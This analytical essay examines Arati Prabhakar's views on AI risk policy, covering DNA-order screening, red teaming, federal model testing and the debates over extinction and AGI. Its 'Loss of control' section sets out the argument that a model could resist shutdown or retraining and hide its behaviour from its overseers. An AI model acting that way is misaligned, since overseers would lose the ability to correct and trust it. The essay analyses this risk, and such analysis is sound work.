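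Prabhakar seems to have recognized this, because she left the question open. Asked whether computing was entering a more controlled era, she said, "I don't know because it's a live topic," and wondered whether control might be like trying to "hold water in your hand". At Brookings, an audience member asked about California's SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. She said she wanted to be aggressive about both risks and benefits, and took no position on the bill. The 2023 order also left open what to do about models with published weights. It acknowledged that users could remove the models' safeguards, and directed the Commerce Department to consult the public and report back.

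Later events suggest that Prabhakar underestimated how much control a government can have over models that companies keep on their own servers. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a government order, according to a headline in the show notes for The Verge's *Who decides when AI is too dangerous?*. Such an order can work while a company holds the only copies, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so her comparison with nuclear material is still right for those models.

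### Screening DNA orders

Someone has to make a dangerous biological design before it can do harm, and many laboratories buy their synthetic DNA from specialist companies. The 2023 order tried to use those purchases as a checkpoint. It gave Prabhakar's office, OSTP, 180 days to write a framework under which sellers would check each ordered sequence against a list of dangerous ones, check who the customer was, and report suspicious orders. Agencies that fund life-science research would then require grant recipients to buy only from sellers who followed the framework.

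Tying the requirement to grant money avoided the need for a new law, and screening works whether a design came from an AI model or a textbook. But the requirement did not cover privately funded buyers, who could still order from sellers that did no screening. A list of known threats is also less useful against new ones, which Prabhakar feared design tools would produce. The order partly addressed this by requiring OSTP to keep identifying dangerous sequences and Homeland Security to stress-test the screening.

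### Medicines before clinical trials

Prabhakar doubted that the protections inside the models were good enough. At Brookings she said that trust in these models "does not rest on a solid foundation". In the Carnegie speech she said users had broken many guardrails within days or weeks of a model's release, in both proprietary and open-source systems. She told Patel that the best current methods of red teaming were "not very good compared to the scale of the challenge". Standard benchmarks did not help much either, because they show how a model does on an exam but little about what happens when people use it. She thought NIST's new AI Safety Institute was right to begin by collecting the best existing methods, but that better ones would take deep research.

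Her comparison of AI with medicines before clinical trials addressed this problem. She made it when the Associated Press asked how realistic it was to demand, as Senator Chuck Schumer did, that AI models be explainable. She suggested that people might come to trust a model through testing, as they do a medicine, even if nobody could explain how it works.

The comparison holds for ordinary uses where mistakes are common enough to count. A hospital can run a diagnostic model on thousands of past cases, compare it with doctors and learn its error rate without knowing why each error happened.

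The comparison with drug trials fails when someone is trying to make the product dangerous. Patients in a trial don't try to turn the pill into a poison, but by Prabhakar's account, some users try to misuse a new chatbot almost as soon as they get access to it. A drug also stays the same after its trial, while developers update AI models and users retrain them or connect them to new tools. And a trial with a few thousand patients can detect a side effect that affects one in a hundred, but no trial of that size can measure the chance of an attack that might happen once in a decade and kill a great many people.

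Prabhakar's comparison also leaves out the law behind clinical trials, which protect the public because the Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market until it passes. The 2023 order required companies to report their red-team results but did not require any particular result before they released a model.

### What AI has since done with software

Both sides of her forecast about software have come true. By June 2026 an Anthropic model had found security problems in every major operating system and browser, according to another headline in the show notes from The Verge. Prabhakar thinks this is good for the world if people also patch the flaws quickly, and bad if attackers find them first.

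Her warning about AI systems that act has also held up. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, broke into companies in the summer of 2026. Concern about the danger is now bipartisan. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) wrote that AI models can find unknown vulnerabilities and carry out complex cyber operations "with minimal human input".

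### Federal testing in late 2026

The federal government now tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, evaluates models before release for cyber, biological and chemical risks, a process that began under Biden. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the companies that have submitted models.

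President Trump added a second process in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which sets up a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to any model that passes a secret threshold before they release it, even to selected partners. Measuring what a model can do is closer to what Prabhakar wanted than counting the operations used to train it, and developers cannot evade it by using a more efficient algorithm. But participation is voluntary, and the new benchmark does not cover biology. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The White House finalized the testing framework in August but had still not published it in September,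 according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about…* (2026).

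## Prabhakar on extinction warnings and human-level AI

Prabhakar seldom raised human extinction herself, so the best evidence of her view is an interview in which Nilay Patel pressed her on it. In *Biden's top tech adviser says AI is a 'today problem'*, Patel said he had heard AI companies argue that unless the government regulates them, market forces will push them to build something that "might kill everyone". He asked whether she believed it and said a policymaker needed a position.

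Prabhakar found it ironic to argue that "it's the end of the world, and therefore we have to drive". She called the conversation about AI safety "very garbled" because it mixed separate problems such as bias, misinformation and new weapons. She wanted to know how each application could go wrong, and cited sexual deepfakes as an example of a devastating harm that was already happening. "We're not philosophers," she said; the job was to act on today's problems and prepare to avoid later ones.

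This position is about how to discuss the question and does not answer it. In her main speeches, testimony and interviews from 2023 and 2024, Prabhakar neither estimated the probability of extinction nor called it impossible.

The irony she pointed to is real, but the heads of AI laboratories have an answer. If several companies or countries can build a dangerous system, a careful developer who stops only changes who builds it first. That reasoning may be self-serving, but it isn't absurd, and the Biden administration argued similarly when it said America had to lead in AI because authoritarian states would misuse it. The irony also doesn't apply to people who warn of extinction but don't run a company. Yoshua Bengio is a university professor, and Geoffrey Hinton had left Google by the time he signed the May 2023 extinction statement.

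A person can also decline to give a number and still take the danger seriously. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed the same statement. Asked for her odds three years later, she told Fortune (2026), "It's not zero," and said that anything beyond that was a guess. She still thought it would be irresponsible for people in her position not to talk about the danger.

Prabhakar does not dismiss all talk of the end of the world. In Alchemist Accelerator's podcast interview *How Public R&D Powers AI & Breakthrough Innovation with Arati Prabhakar* (2026), she described nuclear weapons as able to obliterate "life as we know it on planet Earth". Nuclear weapons already exist, and physicists can explain how they would do this, whereas the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk gave no mechanism.

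### Andreessen's charge of murder

Prabhakar was just as impatient with the opposite extreme. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI would cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented were "a form of murder". Steven Levy paraphrased this to her in the Wired interview carried by Ben's Bites. She had not read the manifesto, but called the claim "such an oversimplified view of the world". In her experience, new technology did bring progress, but only after a lot of work and many choices about how to use it, who gets access and how to manage the downsides.

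She shares part of Andreessen's premise. At Brookings she described an ambition to design and approve new drugs in months rather than decades, and if AI can do that, every year of delay means more deaths. But she disagrees about what causes the delay. She says drug companies keep clinical data to themselves, and that faster design "doesn't really move the needle" unless the Food and Drug Administration also changes how it approves drugs. Lifting restrictions on AI developers would solve neither problem. This example answers Andreessen well on medicine, though it does not show that safety rules never delay anything useful.

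### Catastrophes on different clocks

Prabhakar discussed catastrophe most carefully in her November 2023 speech at the Carnegie Endowment. She said that catastrophes "can play out over many time periods" (Cuéllar and Prabhakar). An AI-aided biological attack, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, could cause disaster within weeks or months. Distorted information might take years to destroy mutual trust and "even the idea of truth itself". Bias could do harm over decades and lifetimes, as people who miss out on jobs and mortgages leave their children with worse prospects. If AI automated discrimination at scale, she said, it could be "catastrophic to the very idea of America".

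The argument corrects a political bias, since governments react more readily to sudden disasters than to slow decline. It also counters the view that discrimination is a minor matter to deal with after the serious risks. But extinction differs from other harms because it rules out recovery, however quickly it happens. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everybody. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild civilization.

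The slow catastrophes Prabhakar describes leave survivors who can respond to them. A family refused a mortgage may never recover the lost wealth, but the country can still change its lending laws. She told the Brookings audience that "putting AI to work" is how people discover the real risks and find ways to reduce them. Engineers have made most technologies safer this way, but the method only works if people survive the mistakes.

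Her middle category, the loss of shared truth, comes closest to answering the objection. People who no longer agree on what is true will struggle to notice their other mistakes, let alone correct them. That could make many further harms irreversible, though she did not develop the point.

The remaining dispute is about probability. A one percent chance of killing all eight billion people is, in expected deaths, as bad as the certain loss of 80 million. Someone who shares Prabhakar's outlook would answer that nobody has any basis for the one percent, and that a large enough harm multiplied by an invented probability can justify anything. That complaint about false precision is fair, but Prabhakar didn't always require a measured risk before acting. She supported precautions against AI-aided biological attacks before anyone had measured how much AI would help an attacker. The biological case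 did have a familiar mechanism and a practical place to intervene, the sale of synthetic DNA.

### The calculator and the dorm room

Her bluntest remarks came on 21 October 2024, in the podcast interview with Tammy Haddad. According to Washington AI Network's *Arati Prabhakar, chief White House science advisor, calls for more federal investment* (2024), she was asked about Sam Altman's prediction of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) "in 1000 days". Altman's September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, was vaguer, saying that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days" and might take longer. A thousand days after the essay is June 2027, and three thousand days is December 2032.

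Prabhakar objected to the subject itself, which she called "the wrong conversation", so a correct date would hardly have changed her answer. She said many people in AI were fascinated by whether a machine could do what humans do, but she was "actually not that interested". The first machine that did something better than she could was her calculator, and she was happy to see it. She thought talk of greater-than-human intelligence showed how little people understand human intelligence. Such conversations were fine, she said, but they made her feel she was in a freshman dorm room at two in the morning, and she liked to "stay in the real world".

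The calculator comparison correctly shows that superhuman performance alone does not make a machine dangerous, since calculators are better than anyone at arithmetic and pose no threat. But a calculator does one kind of task, and only when somebody presses the keys. People who worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI) are concerned about breadth and autonomy. METR's *AGI*, a short guide to the term, gives the common definition as a system that matches or exceeds people across "the vast majority of cognitive tasks", while OpenAI's charter refers to "highly autonomous systems". A system with both qualities could find a flaw in a company's software, write the message that tricks an employee and rent the computers it needs, without a person approving each step. Prabhakar knew that autonomy mattered and had told Patel four months earlier that building models into systems that act creates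 a separate kind of risk.

Her remark about human intelligence is hard to reconcile with her comparison of AI with medicines, which people can test without fully understanding how they work. By the same reasoning, researchers don't need a theory of human intelligence to find out whether a machine outperforms people at chemistry or persuasion, because they can give both the same tasks and compare the results.

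A better version of her argument is that intelligence consists of many different abilities, so an official learns very little from the phrase "greater than human". The same model may outperform specialists in one field and fail at something a child finds easy. Separate tests of its ability to write malicious code, plan over several days or deceive a tester would be far more useful than a verdict on whether it exceeds human level. This fits her insistence on specific applications. But testing abilities one at a time can miss a danger that arises when a system combines them.

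Prabhakar was less skeptical about the technology than the dorm-room joke suggests. Patel thought AI progress had partly leveled off and asked whether large language models could meet the industry's expectations. Prabhakar called this the "classic hype curve" but was "quite confident" that machine learning as a whole would bring very big shifts. She said of language models in particular, "I don't know if it's going to live up to it." The answer would be partly technical and partly practical, since businesses had to find out where the responses were accurate enough for the work.

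Much of the technical doubt has since disappeared. By June 2026, models from the same family as the chatbots Patel was asking about had found flaws in every major operating system. The answer to Prabhakar's practical question still depends on the kind of work.

### Loss of control

Prabhakar's lists of risks leave out the danger at the center of most extinction arguments, that people might lose control of an AI system. Developers shape a model's behavior through training and cannot write its goals in directly, so its goals may differ from those they intended. If the model can plan well, being switched off or retrained becomes an obstacle to almost any goal, and it may learn to hide its behavior from the people who would correct it. With enough ability and access to other systems, it might succeed. Each step of this argument is open to dispute, but none requires a person to intend harm.

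The 2023 executive order covered loss of control. It defined a class of powerful general models by the serious risks they could pose, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, help with powerful cyberattacks, and "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. It also required developers above the reporting threshold to share the results of tests for a model's ability to copy or spread itself. The order was the administration's main AI policy, but Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, did not mention loss of control when she explained it to the public.

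She kept to this pattern until the end of her term. At her last public event in office, in January 2025, she described a dark future that AI could bring, which according to GW Today included biased decisions about housing, lending, criminal justice and health care; surveillance of every click; and so much fraud that people lose trust. In each case, people or institutions misuse AI or use it carelessly.

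She may simply have chosen dangers that her audiences would recognize. Her emphasis on human choices also leaves little room for a system that deceives its makers. She allows for that possibility once in her Carnegie speech, when she warns that advances in AI "have surprised us before, and they will surprise us again".

### A White House colleague who expected AGI

Ben Buchanan, who also served in the Biden White House, as special adviser on AI, predicted "extraordinarily capable AI systems" within a couple of years, quite likely during President Trump's term, in The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025). He said he did not love the term AGI, which he took to mean a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. He was unsure that the next four years would bring quite that, but he expected something like it. He based this on "trend lines that looked very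 clear" from inside the government, where he had no product to sell.

Buchanan also focused less on extinction than on hacking, spying, police states and the poor security of AI laboratories. Unlike Prabhakar, he treated the arrival of much more capable AI as something to prepare for in its own right. He said the companies seldom lobbied him for particular policies and mostly warned the White House that the technology was coming sooner than officials thought.

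Buchanan also gave a more serious version of "therefore we have to drive". He supported restricting sales of advanced chips to China because this could give the United States a lead, which he hoped it would use to work on safety and coordination, possibly with China itself. Klein replied that cutting off a rival's access to the era's central technology might intensify the race. Buchanan shared some of that discomfort but did not regret the controls.

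An official who plans only for specific applications will prepare for biased lending software and DNA orders, but may not prepare for a system that does most office work or for a foreign government's attempt to steal one. Buchanan's forecast looked much less bold in late 2026 than when he made it, which strengthens the case for preparing for both.

### Is AGI a useful idea?

By 2025, many others shared Prabhakar's dislike of human intelligence as a yardstick. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, praised the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for leaving out AGI, which it called an "arbitrary term" with no clear definition. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman had called AGI "not a super-useful term". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had said in April that AGI would arrive in three to five years, but by August he was urging Silicon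 Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI.

Other critics thought the idea of AGI distorted research and politics. In *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argued that it creates an illusion of consensus, because researchers who use the term may be pursuing different things. They also warned that it makes a choice about values look like a purely technical target. An article from Tech Policy Press added that when nobody defines AGI or how to measure it, companies can present almost any result as a step towards it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, argued that the promise of imminent AGI is "tilting the scales" in debates about AI's effects on society.

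These are good reasons to keep the term out of a statute, where a vague definition would invite litigation, but they are poor evidence about what AI will be able to do. AI can become more capable even if people disagree about how to define the term. Buchanan also disliked it but still thought the country should prepare.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Many critics of the extinction warnings go further than Prabhakar and say the warnings distract from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested that claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits.

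The catastrophe headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more overall. The study is strong evidence against the idea that the public worries less about one AI risk when it worries more about another. It is less informative about officials, who have limited time and staff. A senator who spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on mortgage software, and the experiment did not measure that tradeoff.

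### What Prabhakar has said since leaving office

Since January 2025, Prabhakar has spoken mostly about the Trump administration's cuts to research. At a forum reported by the Harvard Kennedy School, she repeated that people will use new technologies for good and for ill. She called the effort to get the benefits while minimizing the risks "the whole ballgame".

She was sharper in the Alchemist Accelerator interview, published on 18 August 2026. The host, Ian Bergman, was alarmed that the public had become fearful of AI and that people had walked out of graduation speeches by AI leaders, and he thought the industry was struggling to communicate the technology's value. "I do not think this is a marketing problem," she answered. She said her friends in technology believed they could improve the public's mood if they stopped "scaring them with AGI" and talked about how great AI was going to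 be. She asked Bergman to imagine living in a town that had already lost its factories, where nobody had helped the people who lost their jobs, and then hearing that all jobs would disappear. She did not think it was irrational for such people to expect that AI would not work out for them.

She had also changed her account of the companies. In 2024 she was astonished at how much time the industry spent asking for regulation. Now she said that, whatever it had asked for, it had done "everything possible to make sure there is no regulation". If she is right, companies that warned of disaster and asked for rules then worked to prevent them. She did not discuss extinction, but she wanted basic ground rules so that developers would know where they stood, and she criticized the government for simply ordering Anthropic to pull a model it had just released.

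Three weeks later the public was discussing little else about AI. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned with a post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the post had drawn more than 110 million views, and that millions of people had just learned that AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, and sometimes far higher. Hinton put the odds of extinction at 10 to 20 percent. These figures are personal judgments, and the spread between them and Ibrahim's "not zero" shows how little the experts agree. Prabhakar attributes public fear to lost jobs and broken promises. That probably explains much of the hostility Bergman had noticed, but it does not explain the alarm in September, which was about whether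 the people building AI expect to survive it.
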